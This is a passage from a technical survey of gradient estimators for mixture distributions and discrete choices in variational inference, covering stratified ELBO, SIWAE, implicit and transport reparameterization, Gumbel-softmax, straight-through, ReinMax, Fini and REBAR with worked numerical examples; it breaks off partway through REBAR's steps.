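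The ELBO is already a weighted sum over components, so the program can compute that sum instead of sampling it. Morningstar and colleagues call this stratified sampling and name the resulting objective SELBO, for stratified ELBO. Draw one point z_k = μ(k) + σ(k)ε_k from each component and compute

α(1) f(z₁) + … + α(K) f(z_K)

The weights are now ordinary factors in front of the terms, and every z_k is a smooth function of its component's parameters, so backpropagation gives unbiased gradients for both the weights and the parameters. Choosing a component no longer adds noise, and the only noise left comes from sampling within each component. In the example, f(z₁) − f(z₂) estimates the 2.19 with a variance of 0.012, about 400 times less than that of the leave-one-out estimate with the same two evaluations.

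Drawing one point from each of the K components requires K evaluations of log p and K² component densities, because each point needs the density of the whole mixture. Hotti and colleagues reduce this by drawing a random subset of S components and one point from each, while keeping all the components in log q(z). This takes S evaluations of log p and S × K densities. With 100 components and a subset of four, that means 4 evaluations and 400 densities instead of 100 and 10,000. They prove that the estimate of the ELBO remains unbiased, whether or not the weights are equal. A faster version also leaves the unselected components out of log q(z). Its estimate is on average below the mixture's ELBO, and a component that is missing from the subset has no influence on the others at that step.

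Morningstar and colleagues compared estimators on their four-peak problem, with 1,000 data points and a network that outputs a four-component mixture for each. The variance of a gradient entry, averaged over all the network's parameters and not only those that set the weights, was 261.4 for the score-function estimator and 0.48 for SELBO. Yet after training, the two scored almost the same on a common, tighter bound (−2.038 and −2.024), and both often missed some of the four peaks. A variance more than 500 times smaller made little difference because the ELBO itself favours mixtures that concentrate on a few peaks. If a posterior has one peak with 90% of the probability and another with 10%, ignoring the smaller peak lowers the ELBO by only −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11. To reach a new peak, a component has to move through a region of very low posterior density, and the ELBO penalises every point it generates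 there.

The proposed cure is another bound, SIWAE, which applies the multi-sample idea to mixtures. Draw T points from each component and compute

log { (1/T) × sum over t and k of α(k) × p(x, z_kt)/q(z_kt) }

A point in a low-density region now contributes little to the sum instead of a large negative logarithm, so components can explore. On the four-peak problem, SIWAE reached −1.505 on the common bound and covered all four peaks. Its gradient variance was 1.16, higher than SELBO's but far below the score function's. In a second experiment, on recognising handwritten digits from a single column of pixels, classifiers trained with SIWAE were more accurate and better calibrated than those trained with the ordinary ELBO.

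However, SIWAE hardly trains the mixture weights when the components are well separated, as the two-normal example shows. Near peak k, q(z) is almost exactly α(k) q_k(z), so the α(k) in front of the ratio cancels the one inside q. With one point per component, the bound is then log(0.9 + 0.1) = 0, which equals log p(x), whatever the weights of q are. The reweighted samples still represent the posterior correctly, but q itself may have the wrong weights.

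Many authors avoid the problem by fixing the weights to be equal. Hotti and colleagues do so because learned weights often lead to collapse onto a few components, and the importance-weighted bounds that would prevent this have drawbacks. These bounds rule out gradually phasing in the KL term, which the best image models rely on, and they can harm the training of the encoder. *Variational Inference with Mixtures of Isotropic Gaussians* (Petit-Talamon, Lambert and Korba, 2025) also keeps the weights uniform, and gives every component a spherical shape to save memory and computation. A mixture with equal weights can still approximate peaks of unequal mass, for example by placing nine of its ten components on one peak, but this uses up components that could have refined the shape elsewhere.

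### One point, with credit for every component

When K evaluations of log p are too expensive, a single point can still inform all the components. Suppose z is drawn from the mixture. The probability that it came from component j is

r(j|z) = α(j) q_j(z)/q(z)

At z = 0 in the example, r is one half for each component, since the point is equally likely to have come from either. The ordinary sampler updates only the component it picked, regardless of r, while the post-stratified estimator updates every component in proportion to r(j|z).

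Its correctness follows from rewriting an average over one component as an average over the mixture:

α(j) × average over q_j of g(z) = average over q of r(j|z) × g(z)

Take g(z) to be the pathwise gradient for component j, which is the slope of f times the speed at which z moves when a parameter of that component changes. The right-hand side then needs only a single point from the mixture. The same averaging improves the score-function estimator for the weights, where it replaces the "1 if k = j" by r(j|z):

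estimate for logit j = (f(z) − b) × (r(j|z) − α(j))

Jankowiak and Karaletsos (2018), in *Pathwise Derivatives for Multivariate Distributions*, first derived the estimator for the component parameters, with a longer argument that uses the transport equation described below. Burroni and Sheldon (2026), in *Gradient Estimation for Mixture Variational Inference*, give an elementary derivation and prove that the estimator has lower variance than simple random sampling, which picks a component and then a point. The variance is lower because of Rao-Blackwellization, as in DisARM, since the post-stratified estimate averages the ordinary one over all the components that could have produced the same z.

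How much variance the averaging removes depends on how much the components overlap. For normals centred at −0.5 and 0.5, the left component gets 38% of the credit for a point at 0.5. For centres at −3 and 3, its share of a point at 3 is about 10⁻⁸, so the point's position already practically determines its label. The averaging then matters only for the few points in the gap, and with the baseline it reduces the variance of the weight estimate from 0.023 to 0.014.

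Jankowiak and Karaletsos tested the idea on a model of baseball batting records with a 20-dimensional posterior. They used 20 overlapping components and compared three estimators. One, which used the score function for the weights and the post-stratified form for the components, learned faster than the plain score-function estimator with nearly the same computation per step.

### Moving the point when the weights change

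Estimators of a different kind give the weights a true pathwise gradient. Graves (2016), in *Stochastic Backpropagation through Mixture Density Distributions*, forgets how the program sampled z and treats the mixture as a single continuous distribution. In one dimension, the cumulative distribution function F(z) is the probability of a value at or below z. For a mixture it is the weighted sum of the components' functions F_k. Any sample can be written as the solution of F(z) = u, where u is uniform between 0 and 1. Now hold u fixed and change the weight α(j). The point z has to move so that F(z) stays equal to u, which gives

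∂z/∂α(j) = −F_j(z)/q(z)

*Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih, 2018) extends the method to many other distributions. The extension is called "implicit" because the program doesn't have to solve F(z) = u for z. It draws z in any convenient way, differentiates F only at that point, and multiplies the result by the slope of f. This gives an unbiased gradient estimate from one point.

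For several dimensions, the method handles the coordinates in order. It uses the cumulative distribution of the first coordinate, then that of each later coordinate given the earlier ones. At each step after the first, it updates the component weights to r(j), the probabilities of the components given the earlier coordinates. The coordinates therefore depend on one another even if the components are simple. The method requires solving a triangular system of equations, and the computation grows with the square of the dimension.

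In the two-normal example, the weights must add up to one, so raising the left weight lowers the right one by the same amount. The velocity of a point, meaning how fast it moves per unit of weight, is then

velocity = −(F_left(z) − F_right(z))/q(z)

| Point z | Density q(z) | F_left − F_right | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0044 | 0.997 | −225 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.977 | −36 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.841 | −7.0 |
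| 3 | 0.199 | 0.500 | −2.5 |

The velocity is symmetric about z = 0, so it is also −2.5 at z = −3. Every point moves left, as it should when the left component gains weight. The average velocity over the mixture is −6, which matches the shift in the mean of q per unit of weight. But speeds vary widely, and the roughly 2.3% of points between −1 and 1 account for a third of the average velocity.

### Transport velocities

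In one dimension, the velocity is the only possible one. In several, many different flows of points can produce the same change in the distribution. Jankowiak and Karaletsos describe all of them with the transport equation, which physicists use for the flow of a fluid. If θ is a parameter of q and v(z) is the velocity of a point at z, the equation is

∂q(z)/∂θ + divergence of [q(z) v(z)] = 0

That is, the density at a place changes only because probability flows in or out. Any v that satisfies the equation gives an unbiased gradient estimate, the slope of f at z times v(z). The proof has three steps:

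∂/∂θ of the integral of f q = integral of f × ∂q/∂θ
= −integral of f × divergence of (q v)
= integral of q × (slope of f) · v

The first step holds because f depends only on z. The second substitutes the transport equation, and the third is integration by parts, which requires the product f q v to vanish far from the origin. This requirement matters in practice because one simple formula for the weight velocities satisfies the transport equation but sends probability off to infinity, and it fails in more than one dimension.

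The gradient estimator for the weights uses a velocity for each pair of components that carries probability from one to the other, and sums these velocities, weighted by the mixture weights. This gives exact formulas for four families of normal mixtures. With K components, the computation grows linearly with the dimension D, as K × D or K² × D depending on the family.

With ten components and f equal to the squared length of z, the transport estimator lowered the variance of the logit gradient by a factor of roughly D compared with the score function. The score function estimator multiplies the score by the whole value of f, which includes contributions from every coordinate, whereas the transport estimator, being pathwise, uses only the slopes of f. On polyphonic music data, a time-series model with two mixture components per step reached a test ELBO of −6.84 with the transport estimator.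 Two biased estimators based on Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to a discrete choice, reached −6.89 and −6.88, with two to eight times more variance in the logit gradient. A model with a single normal reached −6.90. These gains in ELBO are small, and on an image autoencoder all four estimators, including the plain score function, ended within 0.2 of one another. Jankowiak and Karaletsos attribute this to the sharpness of the posterior for each image, which leaves little for a better gradient to improve.

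### Why an unbiased pathwise gradient exists here

He and Wu proved that no pathwise estimator for a plain discrete variable is unbiased for every differentiable f. This result doesn't rule out pathwise gradients for mixture weights, because f receives only the sampled point z, not the component label, and the density of z varies smoothly with the weights. A small change in the weights can therefore be expressed as a small movement of the sampled points, even though sampling them involves a discrete choice of component.

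The proof above depends on three conditions. First, f must depend only on z. If each component had its own decoder, or if picking the left component carried a penalty, f would also depend on the label, and the estimate would be biased because moving z captures only part of the effect. Second, f must have no jumps. If f is 1 for negative z and 0 otherwise, moving weight to the left component raises the average of f at a rate of 0.997, but the pathwise estimate is zero because the slope of f is zero everywhere except at the jump. Third, the density of z must be positive everywhere between the components, because otherwise samples cannot move from one to the other.

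The third condition also connects the two cases, because the mixture approaches a discrete choice between two points as its components narrow. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the velocity at z = 0 is about −80 million. The estimator stays unbiased at every positive width, but its variance grows without limit as the width shrinks. At zero width, there is no density between the two points for samples to move through.

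### Separated modes

The same effect already makes the pathwise estimator impractical at standard deviation 1. In the running example, f is almost flat around each peak and falls from 0.59 to −1.61 inside the gap. The slope, and therefore the estimate, is about zero for a point near a peak. At z = 0, the slope is −2.4 and the velocity is −225, so the estimate is 540. The estimates average to the correct 2.19, but their variance is about 810. The roughly 0.6% of points between −0.5 and 0.5 contribute more than 95% of that variance.

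| Estimator of the weight gradient (true value 2.19) | Points used | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 1 | 810 |
| Score function, no baseline | 1 | 1.06 |
| Score function, average as baseline | 1 | 0.023 |
| The same, with credit for every component | 1 | 0.014 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 4.8 |
| Stratified | 2 | 0.012 |

Reducing the standard error of the implicit estimate to a tenth of the gradient would take about 17,000 points. The example is unfavourable for pathwise methods but not contrived, since the mixture already has the right peaks and only their weights need correcting.

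Choosing a different velocity cannot avoid the problem in higher dimensions. Moving a unit of weight from right to left must carry almost a full unit of probability across any plane halfway between the two components. The density there is tiny, so the average speed of the points on the plane is still 225. The speed rises steeply with the separation between the components. The velocity at the midpoint is −2.8 for centres at −1 and 1, −18 for −2 and 2, and about −7,500 for −4 and 4. Pathwise gradients are well behaved when the components overlap. With centres at −0.5 and 0.5, the velocity is close to −1.1 everywhere between them.

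In *Differentiable and Stable Long-Range Tracking of Multiple Posterior Modes*, Younis and Sudderth (2024) found this instability when training particle filters, which track an object, such as a moving robot, with a set of weighted guesses about its position. At each time step, the filter draws new guesses from a mixture centred on the old ones, and training requires gradients through that draw. On a small test problem with two possible explanations for each observation, implicit gradients were so unstable that no parameter converged. When tracking a car by radar, the filter trained with implicit gradients only if the researchers clipped them aggressively, and even then it did very badly. Some component shapes, such as the Epanechnikov kernel, drop to zero at a finite distance from their centre. If such components do not overlap, the sampling map has a jump and the variance of the gradients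 can be infinite.

### Importance-weighted sample gradients

Younis and Sudderth's alternative leaves the points where they are and changes their importance instead. Draw z from the mixture with its current parameters φ₀, and attach the weight

w(z) = q(z; φ)/q(z; φ₀)

The weight equals 1 when φ = φ₀, so including it does not change the result. Its derivative with respect to φ is the derivative of log q(z), which is smooth and stays moderate in the gap. For the two normals, its size never exceeds 2, while the implicit velocity reaches 225. The method requires computing K component densities per point. Every component that could have produced z receives a gradient, whereas an earlier estimator for particle filters updated only the guesses the filter had selected.

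If the objective is a plain average of f, this is the score-function estimator with the component summed out, the fourth row of the table without its baseline. It therefore uses only the values of f, and it inherits the score function's sensitivity to a large constant in f. Particle filters usually go on to divide the weights by their sum, and this removes the constant. The derivative of the normalised average is

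(1/n) × sum over i of [f(z(i)) − f̄] × s(z(i))

where f̄ is the mean of the n values and s is the derivative of log q. That is the leave-one-out estimator, shrunk by the factor (n − 1)/n.

In the experiments, the method converged smoothly where the implicit gradient failed. A stronger baseline is to cut off the gradient at each draw, which is biased but stable. On a simulated indoor navigation task, the typical position error was 30.6 with importance-weighted gradients and 35.8 with the gradient cut off. The errors varied widely between test sequences, and the researchers trained each model only once on this task, so the advantage is plausible but not well established.

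### Sticking the landing

All these estimators have to deal with log q(z), which depends on the parameters in two ways, through the position of z and directly through the formula for the density. Roeder, Wu and Duvenaud (2017), in *Sticking the Landing*, split the pathwise gradient of the ELBO accordingly:

gradient = [slope of log p(z|x) − log q(z)] × ∂z/∂φ − ∂log q(z)/∂φ

The second term is the score, which has mean zero under q, so the "sticking the landing" estimator drops it and remains unbiased. If q matches the posterior exactly, the bracketed term is zero for every z, and the estimator has zero variance. The ordinary estimator keeps the score term, so its gradients are noisy even at the optimum and the parameters keep fluctuating around their optimal values.

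In code, the change is one line that treats the parameters inside log q as constants. For a mixture, Roeder and colleagues combine this change with stratified sampling. They freeze the parameters in the mixture density but keep the weights in front of the terms trainable. At the exact posterior, f equals log p(x) at every point, so every component has the same outcome and the weight gradient is also zero, without any noise.

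Far from the optimum, the score term can be useful because it sometimes acts as a control variate, cancelling noise in the rest of the gradient estimate. For example, if q is a standard normal and the posterior is a normal with mean zero and variance s², the gradient estimate for the mean of q has variance 1/s⁴ with the score term and (1 − 1/s²)² without it. At s² = 1, where q equals the posterior, these variances are 1 and 0, so dropping the term removes all the noise. At s² = 4 they are about 0.06 and 0.56, so dropping it multiplies the variance by nine.

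Morningstar and colleagues found no significant gain from the method on their four-peak problem, with either SELBO or SIWAE. This fits the theory, because a mixture that misses two of the four peaks is far from the exact posterior. A small bracket also doesn't help much when only the weights are wrong. In the two-normal example, the bracket is zero at both peaks, and all of the variance of 810 comes from the gap between them, where the bracket is nonzero.

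### Which estimator to use

Burroni and Sheldon put the reparameterization-based estimators for mixtures into a common notation and compared them on several benchmarks. Stratified estimators were consistently robust where feasible. Among the methods that use a single point, the post-stratified estimator often performed best. Implicit reparameterization needed the most computation, even though Burroni and Sheldon had made it more efficient and extended it to more distributions. This ranking agrees with the two-normal example, where only the estimator that moves the points is inaccurate.

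How feasible it is to sum over all K components depends on how much compute log p takes and how many choices the model makes in a row. For one mixture with a handful of components, K evaluations are usually manageable, and using subsets of components makes it possible to handle hundreds. Figurnov and colleagues note that in a chain of mixtures, summing out the component at every step multiplies the work by K each time. Ten steps with five components each would need 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, evaluations, while a single-point estimator needs only one pass through the chain.

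## Can a discrete choice be made smooth, and what bias does that bring?

In a mixture, f takes a continuous point as input, but in a plain discrete choice it takes the chosen option itself, so pathwise methods have to smooth the choice. They either evaluate f on a blend of the options or evaluate it on the chosen option and smooth only the derivative of the choice.

### The Gumbel-max trick

Both approaches often start from a way of sampling that adds noise to the logits. For each option, draw u(k) uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

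G(k) = −log(−log u(k))

One way to sample from the softmax is to add independent standard Gumbel noise G(k) to each logit ℓ(k) and pick the option with the largest sum. This selects option k with probability exactly p(k).

The proof treats the pick as a race. The number −log u(k) follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, so dividing it by exp(ℓ(k)) gives a finishing time T(k) with rate exp(ℓ(k)). Since ℓ(k) + G(k) = −log T(k), the largest sum belongs to the option that finishes first. Option k finishes at time t with density exp(ℓ(k)) × exp(−exp(ℓ(k)) t), and any other option j is still running then with probability exp(−exp(ℓ(j)) t). Multiplying these terms and integrating over t gives

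probability that k wins = exp(ℓ(k)) × integral of exp(−Zt) = exp(ℓ(k))/Z = p(k)

where Z = exp(ℓ(1)) + … + exp(ℓ(K)).

All the randomness is now in G, whose distribution does not depend on the logits. A pathwise estimator requires this, but the argmax still prevents us from using one.

### Blending the options

Two papers from 2016 independently replaced the argmax with a softmax. One named the result Gumbel-softmax and the other the Concrete distribution. The blend S has entries

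S(k) = exp([ℓ(k) + G(k)]/τ) / [exp([ℓ(1) + G(1)]/τ) + … + exp([ℓ(K) + G(K)]/τ)]

where τ is the temperature. In the running example, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), suppose the noise is (0.2, 1.3, −0.4). The sums are about (−0.16, −0.31, −2.70), so option 1 wins. The blend is (0.52, 0.44, 0.04) at τ = 1, (0.82, 0.18, 0.00) at τ = 0.1 and almost exactly (1, 0, 0) at τ = 0.01.

The estimator passes S to f and differentiates the whole chain, so f must accept blends. A decoder network that takes a one-hot vector (1 in the position of the chosen option, 0 elsewhere) will usually accept a vector of fractions too, but a program that verifies answers will not. The estimator gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average of f(S), which is a different objective from the average of f over real options.

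### The temperature trade-off

For a yes-or-no choice with probability ½, where yes is 1, no is 0, and f returns its input unchanged, the exact gradient for the logit of "yes" is ½ × ½ = 0.25. The Gumbel-softmax estimate is S(1 − S)/τ, where S is the blend, and we can compute its mean and variance by integration.

| Temperature | Average estimate (exact: 0.25) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.006 |
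| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 4.1 |

At a low temperature nearly every blend is close to a single option, so S(1 − S) is close to zero. Only a near tie gives a useful slope, which can be as large as 1/(4τ). As τ falls, the bias in this example shrinks roughly in proportion to τ², and the variance grows in proportion to 1/τ.

The first row shows a bias of a third even though f is a straight line. Andriyash and colleagues traced this part of the bias to the slope that Gumbel-softmax uses. With two options, the blend rises from 0 to 1 as the underlying uniform number u rises from 0 to 1, so the slope of f times the slope of the blend with respect to u averages to f(1) − f(0), whatever f does in between. Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives the exact gradient. Gumbel-softmax instead uses the slope of the blend with respect to the logit, which does not have this property.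 With the corrected slope, every draw in the first row would return 0.25. Bias remains in models that make several choices, because f still receives blends for the other choices.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator keeps the real pick. It samples option D, evaluates f(D), and takes the slopes g(1) to g(K) of f at that one-hot vector. It then backpropagates as if D had been the vector of probabilities:

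estimate for logit j = p(j) × (g(j) − ḡ), where ḡ = p(1) g(1) + … + p(K) g(K)

The straight-through estimator is the exact gradient formula with slopes in place of outcomes. According to *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, Geoffrey Hinton described the idea in lectures in 2012, and a 2013 paper by Bengio, Léonard and Courville formalised it.

The straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator combines the two methods. It picks D as the argmax of the noisy logits and evaluates f at D, but backpropagates through the blend S computed from the same noise. Because f receives only real options, the estimator also works when a blend makes no sense, as with parse trees. It still needs slopes of f at the real options.

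In *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested temperatures from 0.1 to 5 on autoencoders. The Gumbel-based methods did best at 1 or below, and plain straight-through did best at 1 or above. In the Gumbel version, a lower temperature brings the blend closer to the real pick, which reduces the bias. Plain straight-through makes no such approximation, so a higher temperature only smooths its gradient.

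### Two functions that agree on every real option

The three outcomes in the running example fix f at three points. Taking slopes requires an extension of f to the blends in between, which a neural network provides automatically. Compare two extensions:

f(d) = d1 + 2 d2 + 4 d3
f(d) = d1² + 2 d2² + 4 d3²

Both functions return 1, 2 and 4 for the three options, so their exact gradient is the same, (−0.35, 0.10, 0.25). They differ only on blends of the options. For an even blend, the first returns 2.33 and the second 0.78.

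With the first extension, the slopes are (1, 2, 4) everywhere, so straight-through returns the exact gradient for every sample and has zero variance.

With the second, the slopes are (2, 0, 0) if the sample is option 1, (0, 4, 0) if it is option 2, and (0, 0, 8) if it is option 3. Their average is (1.4, 0.8, 0.8), and ḡ is 1.22 on average. The average estimate is therefore

(0.7 × 0.18, 0.2 × −0.42, 0.1 × −0.42) = (0.126, −0.084, −0.042)

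which has the wrong sign in every coordinate. The average slope for an option is twice its outcome times its probability, so an option looks good simply because the model picks it often. Small steps along this gradient lead to a model that always picks option 1, the worst of the three, and the average outcome falls from 1.5 to 1.

The bias therefore depends on how f behaves at relaxed inputs, which never occur in normal use of the model. Averaging more samples does not reduce the bias, and checking f on real options cannot reveal it. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* treats the extension of f to relaxed inputs as part of the problem specification. This settles which function to differentiate, but the gradient can still point the wrong way for the real choice.

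In *REBAR*, Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the effect by minimising the average of (b − 0.45)², where b is a single variable that is either 0 or 1. Always choosing 0 is best, with a loss of 0.2025 against 0.3025 for 1, but the function is lowest at b = 0.45, a value b can never take. The relaxed estimator converged to a random choice between 0 and 1, while every unbiased estimator learned to choose 0. Lowering the temperature fixed this in this simple case. Plain straight-through has the same problem. Its average gradient is p(1 − p)(2p − 0.9), where p is the probability of choosing 1, so training stops at p = 0.45, with a loss of 0.2475.

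### ReinMax: a second-order correction

The exact gradient can be written in terms of differences between outcomes:

∂J/∂ℓ(k) = p(k) × sum over i of p(i) × [f(k) − f(i)]

Liu and colleagues proved that straight-through, on average, computes this formula but approximates f(k) − f(i) by the slope at option i in the direction of option k. For the extension with squares, the slope at option 1 toward option 3 is −2, although the true difference is +3.

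Liu and colleagues propose ReinMax, an estimator that averages the slopes at the two ends. From option 1 to option 3, the slope is −2 at option 1 and 8 at option 3, so the average is (−2 + 8)/2 = 3. From option 1 to option 2 the average is (−2 + 4)/2 = 1, and from option 2 to option 3 it is (−4 + 8)/2 = 2. All three match the true differences, so ReinMax is exact on average for the squares. It is also exact for the linear extension, where both ends have the same slope, and for any other quadratic f. Liu and colleagues derived it from Heun's method for differential equations, and Wang and Bui showed that it amounts to the trapezoidal rule for computing the area under a curve.

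Averaging two slopes seems to require evaluating f at two options, but one sample is enough, because each sampled option can serve as the start of one difference and the end of another. At τ = 1 the estimate can be written as

½ × (straight-through estimate) + ½ × (g(D) − ḡ) × (score of D)

The second half has the form of a score-function estimate, with a slope in place of the outcome minus its average. It corrects the bias but brings back some of the score function's noise. The table gives the average and variance of the estimate for the third logit, whose exact gradient is 0.25.

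| Extension of f | Straight-through average | Straight-through variance | ReinMax average | ReinMax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Squares | −0.042 | 0.065 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

For the squares, ReinMax returns f(D) times the score for every sample, which is the score-function estimate without a baseline. The correction removes all the bias here, but the variance is as high as if the slopes had not been used.

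If f is not quadratic, some bias remains. With cubes in place of squares, the average ReinMax estimate points in the same direction as the exact gradient but is 1.5 times as long.

In practice the correction usually helps. On a small autoencoder whose exact gradient they could compute, Liu and colleagues found that ReinMax's estimates were closer in direction to that gradient than those of the other biased estimators throughout training. On a 128-variable version of the (b − 0.45)² problem, ReinMax came close to the optimum with exponents of 1.5, 2 and 3, while straight-through did poorly with all three.

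Wang and Bui tried weighting the two slopes unequally and found that equal weights, as in the trapezoidal rule, worked best. More accurate integration rules are harder to use. Simpson's rule needs the slope at the midpoint between two options, which is a relaxed input, and a cubic rule needs second derivatives of f.

### Taking the noise out

Several estimators keep the biased gradient and reduce its variance. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020) introduced the oldest, Gumbel-Rao, in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*. Many different noise vectors lead to the same pick, and the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimate varies with the noise even though f depends only on the pick. Gumbel-Rao averages the estimate over the noise with the pick held fixed, as DisARM does for antithetic pairs.

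The average requires sampling noise that is consistent with a given winner, and the race makes this simple. The winning time is exponential with rate Z, whoever wins. Each loser's time is the winning time plus another exponential time with the loser's own rate, because the time left on an exponential clock does not depend on how long it has been running. Taking minus the logarithm of these times gives the noisy logits. Gumbel-Rao draws them many times, averages the slopes of the resulting blends, and multiplies by the slope of f at the real option, so it evaluates f only once. At any given temperature, its expected value is the same as without this averaging, and its mean squared error cannot be higher.

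The gain is largest at low temperatures. Paulus and colleagues trained models to parse and evaluate short arithmetic expressions of up to ten tokens. At τ = 0.01, accuracy rose from 38.8% with the ordinary estimator to 66.4% with ten noise draws. At τ = 1, it rose only from 65.8% to 66.7%. On autoencoders with 16 options per variable, the test loss improved by 2.0 with batches of 20 images but only by 0.4 with batches of 200, since a larger batch also averages out this noise.

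Wang and Bui applied the idea to ReinMax after first locating the source of its noise. ReinMax is equivalent to twice a straight-through estimate at shifted logits, minus half of an ordinary straight-through estimate. The softmax of the shifted logits lies halfway between p and the sampled option, so these logits change with every sample. On a trained autoencoder with four choices of eight options each, the standard deviation was 7.400 for ReinMax and 2.733 for straight-through. When they shifted the logits using the most likely option instead of the sampled one, ReinMax's standard deviation fell to 2.873. This confirmed that the noise came from the sample-dependent shift, but the change added too much bias to be useful.

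They proposed two remedies in 2026. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy first term with a Gumbel-Rao estimate at the same shifted logits. ReinMax-CV keeps that term and adds a control variate, the difference between a straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimate and its Gumbel-Rao average. This difference should be close to zero on average. In their measurements, ReinMax-Rao had the lowest variance and highest bias of the three, ReinMax had the highest variance and lowest bias, and ReinMax-CV fell in between. The table gives the final training ELBO on handwritten digits (higher is better) for four of their six autoencoders.

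| Estimator | 4 choices of 8 options | 12 choices of 16 | 8 choices of 64 | 30 choices of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | −136.4 | −113.3 | −114.0 | −136.7 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | −127.6 | −100.4 | −103.9 | −99.8 |
| Gumbel-Rao | −125.7 | −109.7 | −112.5 | −102.3 |
| ReinMax | −125.1 | −98.0 | −101.1 | −98.5 |
| ReinMax-Rao | −125.3 | −97.6 | −100.2 | −98.6 |
| ReinMax-CV | −124.9 | −98.2 | −100.7 | −98.1 |

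The new variants improve on ReinMax by less than one unit, and the methods that average over noise take about three times as long. ReinMax-Rao did best with 16 and 64 options per choice. Wang and Bui conclude that low variance matters more as the number of options grows. This is plausible but rests on two configurations. A lower mean squared error also does not guarantee better training, since Gumbel-Rao did worse than the noisier estimator it was designed to improve in three of the table's four columns.

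Tuning can matter much more than any of these refinements. With 30 choices of 10 options each, Liu and colleagues had reported −112.6 for plain straight-through, 24 units better than Wang and Bui's result.

### A relaxation built from diffusion

*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* introduces REDGE, which replaces the Gumbel noise with a smooth path from a diffusion model. A diffusion model turns Gaussian noise into data in small steps, and each step needs a prediction of the clean result. A neural network usually has to learn this prediction, but for a discrete choice it has an exact formula, softmax(ℓ + αx/σ²), where x is the current noisy point and α and σ are the known amounts of signal and noise in it. The whole path from noise to a near-one-hot vector is therefore differentiable and needs no training.

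With a single step, x contains no signal, so the prediction is p itself and the method reduces to straight-through. With more steps, if the last one starts from very little noise, the path ends almost exactly at a single option. The paper proves that the gradient then vanishes for almost every starting point. The noise level before the last step therefore acts as the temperature. The paper recommends keeping it moderate and using three to five steps.

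No biased estimator did best in every experiment. One experiment used gradients to steer a pretrained model that fills in Sudoku grids. REDGE raised the share of puzzles solved from 1% to 89%, and the best earlier estimators reached the mid-80s. In a second test, which optimised the grids directly without the pretrained model, the best estimators solved more than 90%, but REDGE and Gumbel-softmax lagged behind. In a third, which steered an image generator that picks each of 576 codes from 16,384 options, plain straight-through did about as well as REDGE and far better than ReinMax.

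### How far exactness can go

Straight-through is exact when f is linear and ReinMax when f is quadratic, but He and Wu's impossibility result shows that no estimator of this kind is exact for every differentiable f. For example, replacing each d(k) in the linear extension with 3d(k)² − 2d(k)³ keeps the three outcomes at 1, 2 and 4 but makes the slope zero at every real option. Straight-through, ReinMax and any other estimator that multiplies the slope at the sampled option by some factor then return zero for every sample, while the exact gradient is still (−0.35, 0.10, 0.25).

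He and Wu's general proof uses the same idea. If a small change in a parameter alters the probability of some option, and no other option lies arbitrarily close to it, there is a smooth bump that equals 1 at that option, is flat there, and is zero around all the others. The average of the bump is the option's probability, so the gradient of the average with respect to the parameter is not zero, but the bump's slope is zero at every sample.

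Their method, Fini (October 2026), asks for less. It applies to variables whose options are numbers, such as counts. The estimate is w(Z) f′(Z), where Z is the sampled number, f′ is the slope of f, and w is the pathwise weight, a factor chosen in advance. Fini requires the estimate to be exact on average for every polynomial f up to some degree D. This gives D equations, one for each power of Z:

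average of w(Z) Z^(d−1) = (1/d) × gradient of the average of Z^d, for d = 1 to D

Many weights satisfy them, and Fini takes the one with the smallest mean square, which also has the smallest variance. The solution is a polynomial in Z of degree D − 1 at most. For a Poisson variable with mean λ and parameter log λ, the degree-2 weight is

w(Z) = (Z + λ)/2

For f(Z) = Z², the average of w(Z) × 2Z is 2λ² + λ, which is the exact gradient.

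For functions outside this class, He and Wu bound the bias:

|bias| ≤ M × [√m(2D)/D! × ‖w‖ + √m(2D+2)/(D+1)! × ‖s‖]

M is the largest absolute value of the (D+1)th derivative of f, m(k) is the average of |Z − a|^k around a fixed number a, and ‖w‖ and ‖s‖ are the root mean squares of the pathwise weight and the score. The bias is small if f is close to a polynomial of degree D over the range Z usually covers. The bound can be very loose. With λ = 1, D = 2, a = 1 and f(Z) = Z³, it allows a bias of about 13, but the actual bias is 0.5, since the estimator averages 10.5 and the exact gradient is 10.

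Raising the degree D reduces the bias for smooth functions but can add variance. For a Poisson variable with mean 0.01, the variance of the pathwise weight is 0.0025 at degree 2 and about 1.06 at degree 4. In He and Wu's experiments, the best degree depended on the task.

On an autoencoder with a linear decoder, where degree 2 is exact, Fini's gradient error had about a fifth of the standard deviation of EAT-cubic's, a specialised Poisson estimator with a tuned temperature. With nonlinear decoders on handwritten digits, the training ELBO was −118.6 for degree 3, −118.9 for degree 2, −120.1 for EAT-cubic and −125.9 for ReinMax, which has to treat the count as a choice among many options. On a model of neural activity, Fini and EAT-cubic tied. ReinMax predicted held-out words best on one of two topic-modelling datasets. He and Wu suggest that its bias happened to help there, because Fini stayed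 closer to a low-variance unbiased reference.

For an unordered choice among K options, the same equations at degree 2 give ReinMax if the pathwise weights must be symmetric matrices. Minimizing the mean square instead gives a different estimator, which Hooper and Shekhovtsov also derived in 2026. That estimator does not consistently outperform ReinMax, so for the choices this report mainly covers, Fini is more useful as an explanation of ReinMax than as a replacement for it.

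### Removing the bias with a control variate

An estimator that must be right for every f has to use the values of f at real options, as the score function does. Tucker and colleagues' REBAR keeps the score-function estimate and uses the relaxation only to cancel its noise. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Draw Gumbel noise, and compute the pick D and the blend S from it.
2. Draw new noise that is consistent with D, as in Gumbel-Rao, and compute a second blend S̃.
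3. Evaluate f at D, S and S̃.
4. Return, for logit j,

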